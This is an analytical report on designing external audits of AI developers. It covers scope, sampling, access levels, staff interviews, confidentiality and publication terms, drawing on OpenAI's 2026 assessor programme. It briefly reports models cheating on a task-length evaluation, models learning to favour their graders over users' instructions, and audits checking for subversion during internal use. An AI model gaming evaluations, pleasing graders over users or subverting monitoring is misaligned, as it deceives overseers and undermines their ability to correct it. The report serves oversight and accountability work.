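CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, the day their summer pilot began. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, and the public summary came out on 22 October. The cut-off date made the finding precise, but it also meant that the finding was three months old when it was published.

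An audit's age matters more when the company is changing quickly. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, so an audit of the first month would have provided little information about the sixth.

If an audit covers a past period, the developer can no longer change how it behaved, but the auditor has to work from whatever records survive. Auditing a future period lets the auditor watch events and stage tests, but a developer that knows the dates can behave better than usual during them. For the monitoring promise, it would make sense to combine several past months with a few unannounced checks.

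Brundage and colleagues propose varying the timing of audits by subject. Auditors would examine slow-changing subjects such as governance and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true. For example, a finding about monitoring might lapse when the developer opened a new computing cluster.

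### Whether the promise was enough

An auditor can take its criteria from the developer's own promises, from an outside standard, or from its own judgement of the risk. Few outside standards exist so far. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told its critics that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. So in practice the parties have to decide whether the auditor should check only that the developer kept its promises, or also judge whether the promises are good enough.

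Checking only whether a developer kept its promises has strong advantages. The developer wrote the criterion, so it can hardly call it unfair, and two competent auditors with the same records should reach the same answer. The auditors don't have to settle how dangerous AI is first. If they also judge whether the promises are sufficient, they have to rely on views that experts dispute, and the developer might reasonably worry that it has invited in people who think it shouldn't be building the model at all. Checking promises is also quicker, which matters because only a few dozen organisations can do the work.

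A company can pass a check against its own promises by promising very little, and the White House Accord has the same weakness. The check also penalizes developers that volunteer commitments. A developer that monitors 90% of internal use fails if it promised more, while a rival that monitors 40% and promised nothing does not. People who might be harmed by an AI system presumably care more about how much use is monitored than about how much was promised.

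Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to judge a company's practices against its stated policies, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practice. Best practice is a weak criterion in a young industry, because even the best company may not be doing enough. Apollo's approach avoids this problem by starting from what safety would require, but it depends on Apollo being right about that.

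A two-part report would keep most of the advantages of each approach. In the first part, the auditor would state, with figures, whether the developer did what it promised. In the second, the auditor would give an opinion on whether the measure is adequate and explain which risks it considered, its reasons and how sure it is. For the two developers above, the first part would record that one company broke its promise and its rival made none. The second would show that the company that broke its promise leaves a tenth of its internal use unmonitored, while the rival leaves more than half, so people who read both parts would not mistake the rival for the safer company. Keeping the parts separate also means that a dispute about the opinion need not cast doubt on the facts.

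Some developers would accept the first part and refuse the second. An audit of promises alone is still worth having, as long as its title makes the limited scope clear and nobody presents it as a finding that the company is safe. If a developer will accept both parts, the two-part report seems clearly better.

### How much confidence the work can support

Auditors can check the same claim quickly or thoroughly, and a reader needs to know which. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how thorough an audit is.

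| Level | Evidence | Confidence it permits | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | A more complete view of risk across the company | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the whole company, without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
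| AAL-4 | Evidence that holds up even if the company is dishonest | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. For the monitoring promise, an auditor at AAL-1 might check the developer's list of where the model runs against the logs. At AAL-2, the auditor would build much of that list independently from computing records and interviews. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out a cluster that the company was deliberately hiding, which nobody can do yet.

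Higher levels presumably take longer, because the auditor has to confirm facts that they would accept on the company's word at a lower level. Outside work on frontier models has so far lasted between four business days (the time SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra) and four months (Apollo's pilot).

The industry prefers a more flexible approach. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of the forum's member companies, argues for "fit-for-purpose" assessments. Developers would choose the timing and depth of outside work most likely to produce useful results, given the model, its intended use and how close it is to a dangerous capability. An outsider might confirm the developer's own tests, test the conclusion with different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for a model far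 from any danger threshold, while a model near one might also need testing with different methods.

This is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators, and the forum says its report doesn't cover AI auditing more broadly. But the developer decides the purpose, and it also decides how far its model is from the threshold, which may be exactly what an outsider ought to check. An assurance level gives readers some protection against this, because a developer that chose a light assessment would have to accept a low grade.

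A test's result can also depend on the model's budget and on which successes count. OpenAI's playbook cites a test of hacking ability by Britain's AISI, in which performance rose by up to 59% when the testers increased the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Performance was still rising at the highest budget. In another of the playbook's examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes that the model had achieved by cheating. A scope that specifies only which ability to test would allow either budget in the first case and either estimate in the second.

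### Reviewing a test without rerunning it

Sometimes it isn't practical for an outsider to repeat a developer's work. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could make gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, highly dangerous in biology or hacking by training it further, so it tried to do this itself. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments on that scale. OpenAI therefore asked outside experts to review its methods and results.

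The review took several weeks. OpenAI gave the reviewers records of the tests and details of the extra training, and they recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. The review is a good example of fitting an assessment to its purpose, because an outsider's weak imitation of the experiment might have given false reassurance.

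The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when someone runs the test. If a wrong setting had made the extra training less effective than OpenAI thought, the reviewers might have approved a sound design without noticing the error. An auditor could reduce this risk by choosing one or two experiments and watching the developer rerun them. The forum says assessors who replicate tests commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and the same rule would work for choosing which experiments to rerun.

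Transluce's review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the later stages of a model's training is similar. Such a review can be very useful, because the people who wrote a test are badly placed to notice that it may be so easy that every model passes, or may measure something other than what its name suggests. But Transluce could find the tests excellent without learning whether OpenAI ran them properly, whether anyone acted on bad results, or how the models behave in everyday use inside the company. Mother Jones adds that Transluce can work only with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

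### Choosing what to sample

No auditor can look at everything, so somebody has to pick. Suppose that a developer has completed 20 training runs and that 3 of them have a fault, such as rewarding the model for hiding its mistakes. An auditor who draws 5 runs at random will miss all three faulty ones with probability

(17/20) × (16/19) × (15/18) × (14/17) × (13/16) ≈ 0.40.

That gives the auditor about a 60% chance of catching at least one. Drawing a single run at random gives a 15% chance, and the auditor would need to draw 12 runs to reach 95%.

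If the developer chooses which training runs the auditor examines and knows which ones have faults, the auditor may find none. For example, a developer could withhold three faulty runs out of 20 and offer the other 17. The auditor would then correctly report that it had examined 85% of the company's training runs and found no faults.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every faulty run it examines. If its tests detect only half of those runs, the chance of finding at least one with 5 random draws falls from 60% to about 34%. A clean sample also doesn't prove that faulty runs are rare. Even if 8 of the 20 runs were faulty, 5 random draws would miss them all about 5% of the time.

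METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. This choice is better than a run OpenAI picked without giving a reason, because faults in the largest run are likely to matter most and a simple selection rule makes it hard for the company to steer the auditor towards a harmless run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which tests to try next, subject to the access and safety arrangements it has agreed with OpenAI.

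The scope leaves out every smaller run and the earlier stages of training. If METR finds nothing, OpenAI can't claim that its other runs are clean, and if METR finds a fault, nobody will know how common it is. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. For a second phase, METR could examine the largest run and a handful of others drawn at random. It would need a complete list of runs, because otherwise OpenAI could influence the sample by leaving runs off the list.

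### Changing the scope after work begins

An auditor often learns what to ask for only after starting, for example when it finds a cluster in the monitoring logs that nobody had mentioned. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to adjust the scope as such issues emerge, and to choose their own measures instead of simply validating the company's. The company would have a chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions.

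A developer can't be expected to let an audit expand without limit, since it may have agreed to three weeks of work on one system and end up with an inquiry into the whole company. A workable rule might let the auditor pursue any evidence that bears on an agreed claim, but require the developer's consent to examine a new one. Under that rule, the auditor could examine the unexpected cluster but would need consent to examine the company's defences against spies.

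Apollo's pilot with OpenAI shows how ambiguous wording can lead to disagreement over scope. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the terms restricted Apollo's access to agreed claims and to specific models and evaluation periods. OpenAI's announcement promised access to "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training".

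*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (Elbadil, 2026), a technical employee of the company replied that the part in question was the full training run of a frontier model. Both are brief accounts in minor outlets of what seems to have been largely an argument on social media, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. Both sides may be describing the same training run. But even if the employee is right, one run has little bearing on Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, had complained of "very narrow scopes" when OpenAI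 announced the programme.

The word "selected" probably caused much of the trouble, because both sides could sign while expecting different things. An agreement that named the models, or gave a rule for choosing them, would have exposed the disagreement before six people moved in.

### A scope statement for the monitoring promise

For the developer that promised to monitor all internal use of its newest model, a one-page scope statement might read as follows.

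1. Claim. The developer monitors all internal use of its newest model. "Use" means any job that runs the model, whether a person or software started it, and includes training and testing. "Monitor" means that software records what the model does, and that a person or a second model reviews every alert within 24 hours.
2. Models. The audit covers the most capable model that the developer has trained, released or not, and every version made from it, including versions without safeguards.
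3. Places. The audit covers every machine on which the developer or its contractors run the model, including rented machines.
4. Period. The audit covers 1 June to 30 November 2026. The auditor will also report any major change to the monitoring system between that date and publication.
5. Criteria. Part one compares the developer's conduct with the claim as item 1 defines it. Part two gives the auditor's opinion on whether such monitoring would reveal dangerous behaviour early enough for someone to stop it.
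6. Work. The auditor will use computing and billing records to list the places where the model runs, compare that list with the monitoring logs, and check 60 jobs that it draws at random. It will stage ten incidents without warning the staff who handle alerts.
7. Changes. The auditor may add any system on which it finds evidence that the model runs. Removing a system requires the agreement of both parties, and the report will list each removal with the reason.
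8. Gaps. The report will list everything in items 1 to 6 that the auditor could not check.

The sample size of 60 jobs is a compromise. If one job in 20 escaped monitoring, a random sample of that size would include at least one such job about 95% of the time. But it could easily miss a problem that affected one job in a thousand, so the auditor also compares the full list with the logs.

A developer could make this statement meaningless with a few small edits, each with a plausible justification. It could define "use" as only sessions that an employee starts, on the grounds that automated jobs are too numerous to review. It could define "newest model" as the newest public one, on the grounds that unreleased models are commercially sensitive. It could define "monitor" as software storing a record, whether or not anyone looks at it. It could also shorten the period to one week to save the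 engineers' time, and remove part two on the grounds that no agreed standard exists.

The hardest edit to spot would be in item 6. If the auditor takes its list of places from the monitoring system instead of from computing and billing records, it will find that the developer monitors every place on the list, because a place that nobody monitors would not be on it.

The effects of these edits also multiply. Suppose the model runs 10,000 internal jobs in the six months. Leaving out automated jobs might reduce these to 2,000, and leaving out unreleased versions might reduce them to 500. Limiting the audit to one week of the 26 would then leave about 19. The auditor could check all 19, find a record of each, and truthfully report that the developer had monitored 100% of the internal use within the scope of the audit.

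## Agreeing access to models, records and staff

A broad scope is of little use if the auditor can't see what it covers. Suppose the monitoring audit covers ten computing clusters, but the developer lets the auditor open the logs of only two. The auditor has to take the developer's word for the other eight, and the report's title will still refer to all internal use. An auditor who can only send questions to the model can't check any of the ten.

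Access also includes time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, rerun odd results and fix mistakes. This helps the developer as well as the public, because a rushed evaluator may report a danger that isn't there.

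### What each kind of access can show

The simplest form of access lets an auditor send the model questions and read its answers. A dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but even a thousand harmless answers are much weaker evidence that it can't give a dangerous one, especially if they come from the public product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that query limits may leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

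An auditor can learn more by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests, with the outside filters switched off. If the public version answers 2 out of 100 questions about making a weapon and the helpful-only version answers 70, the model has the knowledge and the public's safety depends on the refusals and filters. If both versions answer 2, the model probably knows little about the subject.

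Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces can help an auditor tell whether a model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because it didn't try, and they may contain plans that never appear in the answer. A trace that shows no problems is weaker evidence, since a model may not write down everything that affects what it does.

Checkpoints let an auditor see how a tendency developed. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. An auditor with only the final model might notice this preference but wouldn't know that it grew during training. Training data and reward records could help explain why it grew.

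An auditor needs a developer's own records to determine whether it monitors all internal use. These include the monitor's source code, which shows what it is supposed to record, and the logs of what it actually recorded on a given day. Incident reports and risk reviews can show what managers knew and how they decided to respond.

Auditors may also struggle to read everything they are given. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes METR's arrangement with Anthropic but predicts that the six METR employees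 there will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

Internal messages are valuable to an auditor because staff write them for each other. An engineer might complain in a chat channel that a new cluster has no logging, months before anyone mentions it in an official document. But the messaging system also holds customers' data, legal advice, personal matters and secrets that have nothing to do with the audit, so a developer has good reason not to open all of it. The developer could open only the channels of the teams that run the model and the monitor, and let the auditor run agreed searches on the rest.

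Interviews are often the quickest way to find out which records to ask for. An engineer can explain in two minutes that the logs for one cluster are kept in a different system, which an outsider might take weeks to discover. Interviews should be private, because few people will describe a manager's mistake in front of that manager. The auditor should check what employees say against the records where possible, since people misremember things and some have grudges.

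### Access levels and the EU Code

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify what these involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and believe each corresponds to one of the Code's standards, although they expect the standards may change.

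| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the output, sometimes with reasoning traces | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the model's internals | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
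| AL3 | White-box: full access, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

An auditor with AL2 access might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which an auditor at AL1 can't. Suppose a developer claims that its model, when someone asks it a particular dangerous question, begins its answer with "First, obtain" less than once in 100,000 attempts. At AL1, the auditor can only ask the question again and again. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of never seeing those words in *n* attempts is

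(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For *p* = 1/100,000, this falls to 5% only when *n* is about 300,000, so the auditor would need about that many attempts in which those words never appeared to support the claim with 95% confidence. At AL2, the auditor could calculate the probability from the figures for a single query. The result would apply only to that wording, and the auditor would still have to check a range of others because a dangerous answer could begin in many ways.

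An auditor needs AL3 to check a claim that further training couldn't make a model dangerous. Inspecting the model's internals doesn't show what further training would do, so the auditor has to train it. OpenAI did this kind of training on its own model, gpt-oss, to try to make it dangerous.

Even AL3 might not be enough to check the monitoring promise. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the levels mostly cover information about the model, such as its training data, deployment settings, test results and safeguards. An auditor could have all of that and still not know about a cluster the developer had forgotten to monitor.

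### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The phrase is vague because companies don't let every employee see everything. Six days later, signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked for access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' data, and for one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. In October, METR suggested that outsiders who run experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR's definition seems the best because it ties access to the work the outsider is doing.

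OpenAI's November agreements provide less than this. ITPro quotes the company as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers. Terms differ between assessors. Apollo's are reported by Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, and by UA.News. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail.

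| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; reasoning traces and rewards; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run only, in the first phase |
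| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning traces; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The vaguest terms of the four, according to Mother Jones |

Auditors who work inside a company don't necessarily get access to its models' internals. The announced terms for Apollo and Transluce cover a lot of information, but on the scale used by Charnock and colleagues, queries and reasoning traces count as black-box access. Only Goodfire's work clearly involves internals.

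Apollo's agreement also lets OpenAI withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but will be hard for Apollo to enforce, because Apollo can't see what is withheld and an unfavourable document may well also contain a trade secret. A list of everything withheld, with the reason and the name of the person who decided, would help. Under a similar arrangement, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

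The rules on talking to staff drew the most criticism. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

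OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards in its reply. It also said that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard for this. According to Charnock and colleagues, even AEF-1 requires only "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question, which leaves room for disagreement. But that doesn't explain why the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo has said that the pilot doesn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes.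 Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them, but he concludes, correctly given the announced terms, that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that access will deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details. The November programme is also much larger than the summer pilot. If everyone works full time, Apollo's six people will spend about 17 times as long at OpenAI as the two researchers who examined its monitoring in July and August.

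How much the limits matter depends on the claim. Transluce is reviewing a set of tests, and it could do that well with the tests, their results and a few people who can explain them. Apollo has a harder task because one of the four claims it is assessing is that no model has attempted subversion while in use inside OpenAI. It needs to know where OpenAI uses its models and what staff have noticed, and messages and unplanned conversations would help a great deal with both.

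### Employees who talk to auditors

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them suspected they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical point of contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced its November programme, he wrote that the September pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

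The two accounts may overlap, since an employee who tells an evaluator about an unreleased model is both communicating with an evaluator and sharing sensitive information. Whether that breaks a rule depends on what the company had authorised, and outsiders can't judge this without seeing the messages and the rules.

Other employees can't easily judge it either, so the dismissals could discourage them from talking to auditors even if OpenAI acted properly. A cautious engineer who doesn't know exactly why a colleague was dismissed will answer only the questions auditors ask. This is a particular problem for a point of contact, who passes information to outsiders every day and may have to make dozens of small decisions about what to share.

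An approval list increases the risk for employees because the company knows who could have spoken to the auditor. If an auditor interviews 5 people and reports a problem that one of them mentioned, the company has only 5 people to suspect, rather than the 40 it would have after 40 interviews. The rule for unlisted staff is riskier still, because the company learns that an employee approached the auditor before the employee can report, for example, that a manager left a cluster unmonitored.

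Developers need some control over auditors' interviews with staff. An employee might use an interview to pursue an unrelated grievance, or reveal a training method that the auditor doesn't need to know about. A developer could address this by limiting which topics are discussed instead of which employees are interviewed. For example, the agreement might put the design of the next model off limits but let the auditor choose whom to interview from a full list of the relevant teams. It should also say in writing that an employee who truthfully answers an auditor's question about an agreed claim has not broken any confidentiality rule. The agreement could require the company to show the board's safety committee its reasons before dismissing anyone who spoke to the auditor.

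The open letter from September asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding, for reaching unflattering conclusions. It doesn't ask for the same protection for employees who talk to evaluators. The signatories say their list isn't comprehensive, and protection for employees would be a good addition, because an employee usually has more to lose than a visiting researcher.

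### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers can guard against leaks without keeping auditors away from the evidence. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood were escorted and used company devices, but they still saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. Reuters reports that the two organisations described this as "a deep level of access". Transluce will also work on site with OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest.

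Charnock and colleagues list many further precautions that other industries already use. A company can give an auditor an account that expires automatically, restrict it to what the auditor's role requires, and record which files the auditor opens. For the most sensitive documents, it can set up an on-site review room, sometimes called a clean room, where people can read them but can't take copies away.

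Access to the model's internals needs different protection. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out its size and parts of its design, and anyone who stole the full weights would have the model itself. Structured access lets an auditor run certain tests on the internals through a controlled interface without holding the weights. Other tools would let an auditor analyse data inside protected hardware without seeing the data directly, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

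Because no device policy can stop people from remembering what they saw, OpenAI's announcement includes cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols. Some evaluators also have their own rules. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

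It is reasonable to ban auditors who have watched a training run from moving straight to a rival developer, but auditors are scarce, and a long ban would reduce how many audits each can do. An auditor whose assignments last four months can complete three a year. With a six-month wait before each move to a competitor, the average falls to 1.2. Developers could keep the wait short for auditors who saw only monitoring logs and reserve long bans for those who learned how the company trains its models.

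Some security measures also make an audit less effective. Having an escort sit in on an interview defeats the interview's purpose, though an escort in the server room does little harm. A record of every file the auditor opens could help trace a leak, but it would also show managers what the auditor suspects while they still have time to prepare an explanation. The developer could keep such records with a security team that has no part in the work under audit, and let that team open them only if it suspects a leak.

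## Writing the confidentiality and publication terms

Auditors who read a developer's logs, source code and training records learn things they can't publish. Developers therefore usually ask them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before work starts, and they have good reasons to. The difficulty is that a single NDA often applies one rule to four different things:

- the developer's information, such as how it trained a model;
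- the evidence, such as a count of unmonitored jobs or the notes from an interview;
- the conclusions, such as a finding that the developer didn't keep its promise;
- the contract, including any power it gives the developer over the report.

Rivals could profit from learning a developer's training method. News that the developer left some internal use of its models unmonitored might embarrass it, but would be of almost no use to rivals. Secrecy about the audit contract is the hardest to justify, because readers who don't know that the developer could have blocked a report may take the absence of bad news as a good sign.

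The parties have to decide who may see each piece of evidence. The share of jobs that went unmonitored reveals little about a company's technology, but a list of the unmonitored machines would help an intruder until the developer began monitoring them. Interview notes could reveal which employee spoke to the auditor.

### Who should receive what

For an audit of the promise to monitor all internal use, the parties might divide the material like this.

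| | Management | Board committee | Regulator | Other auditors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's information | Has it already | If a finding makes no sense without it | When the law requires it | If their work needs it, under an NDA | No |
| Evidence | Yes, without interviewees' names | Yes, without interviewees' names | On request, in confidence | If their work needs it, under an NDA | Main figures, with every cut marked |
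| Conclusions | Yes | Yes, at the same time as management | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except security arrangements |

The board committee should get the conclusions at the same time as management. If managers see them first, they can negotiate the wording before any director has seen the original version.

People drafting an NDA can easily forget to let auditors talk to one another. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions that METR received permission to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had observed while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Without such permission, two auditors might each hold half the evidence of a fault and both miss it. The parties can also change who sees the material during the review. Anthropic first shared its draft with a small team at METR, which could later discuss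 it with the rest of METR's core staff.

### The clauses OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. Developers rarely publish contract language, and these excerpts show how a few ordinary clauses can together give a developer control over almost everything an outsider learns. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they cover tests of models rather than audits of the company, so its 2026 agreements may differ.

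One clause lets the outside organisation, which the contract calls the supplier, make non-commercial use of its work for research and academic publication. The supplier must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve any publication in writing beforehand. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's reply and name nobody who could overrule a refusal. The clause also allows for contracts in which OpenAI owns the supplier's work and licenses it back to the supplier.

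Another clause defines confidential information to include the supplier's own work product. An auditor's counts, charts and conclusions would therefore be OpenAI's confidential information, even if the auditor produced them with its own methods. The supplier must hold them in strict confidence and not disclose them "to others". The excerpts contain no exception for a regulator or another auditor. They also leave unclear whether a supplier could raise a concern with OpenAI's directors without going through the managers who hired it. The supplier may still use what it already knew, what it rightfully learns from someone else, and anything that becomes public through no fault of its own.

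The same definition covers the terms of the agreement. Read literally, it would stop a supplier from telling readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI has partly undone this by publishing the excerpts, since anyone can now quote them. A supplier might still need permission to confirm which excerpts appear in its own contract.

The outputs of unreleased models are also confidential, as is any work the supplier did using those models. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the supplier proposes to publish, so releasing it removes this obstacle for most test results, although the supplier still needs written approval. But the definition covers every version and snapshot of a model, and developers don't normally release training checkpoints or helpful-only versions. If an auditor compared a public model with its helpful-only version, the results from the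 helpful-only version would stay confidential after the launch.

Another excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different agreement. It ends confidentiality two years after the developer discloses a piece of information. An auditor told of a monitoring gap on 1 October 2026 could describe it on 1 October 2028, but by then the developer would probably have replaced both the model and the monitor. Trade secrets, however, stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A developer could plausibly claim that the design of its monitoring software is a trade secret. It would have more trouble claiming this about the fact that the software missed some sessions, because a competitor couldn't do much with that information.

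This agreement also lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval, so an auditor can repeat a test after launch and publish the new results. That helps with tests of what a model can do, but nobody outside the company can repeat an inspection of its internal logs.

Finally, the recipient may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let the other party take part in the proceedings. A state attorney general with a valid subpoena could probably obtain an audit report this way, though OpenAI could contest it. The exception does not cover an auditor who volunteers a worrying finding to a regulator. That auditor would need other protection, perhaps from a whistleblower law.

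OpenAI seems to have exercised less control than the wording allows. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it strongly supported the arrangement as a way to try out methods without extra friction.

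METR's experience is good evidence that a developer's right to approve a report needn't distort it. But OpenAI had little reason to object in this case, because METR had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Nobody knows how well the informal understanding would hold if a finding could stop a launch.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

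In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers what outside evaluators were allowed to publish. OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish freely if they tested a released model on their own, but needed approval to describe work they had done before the release. OpenAI sometimes wrote its own summary and showed it to the evaluator first. It also included excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and had "the final say" over what went into them.

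Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, reported some of the most generous terms, including a commitment made in advance to reproduce an independently written report without redactions. But it preferred not to name its evaluators, which made the claim hard to check.

The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 index compares eight companies. Much of it relies on the companies' own answers, and it covers one model from each.

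| Company | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also summarises their main findings |
| OpenAI | Much the same as in July |
| Google DeepMind | Outside organisations, which it doesn't name, hand over their analyses and raw data; Google DeepMind's staff rate the harms and write the reports |
| xAI | Evaluators, which it doesn't name, may publish after company review or possible redaction |
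| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval after the model's release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | The index found no mention of external testing |

Google DeepMind's terms are the most restrictive in the table because the public never reads the evaluators' own words. Readers can't tell whether the developer's staff have summarised them fairly. Company review with possible redaction is more common. How much it restricts an evaluator depends on details the survey didn't cover, such as what the company may redact and whether the evaluator may disclose that the company redacted something.

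### Agreements that limit the developer to redactions

Google and Meta accepted looser terms in early 2026, when they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's study of how AI companies use their own models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report, which none of the four had a right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

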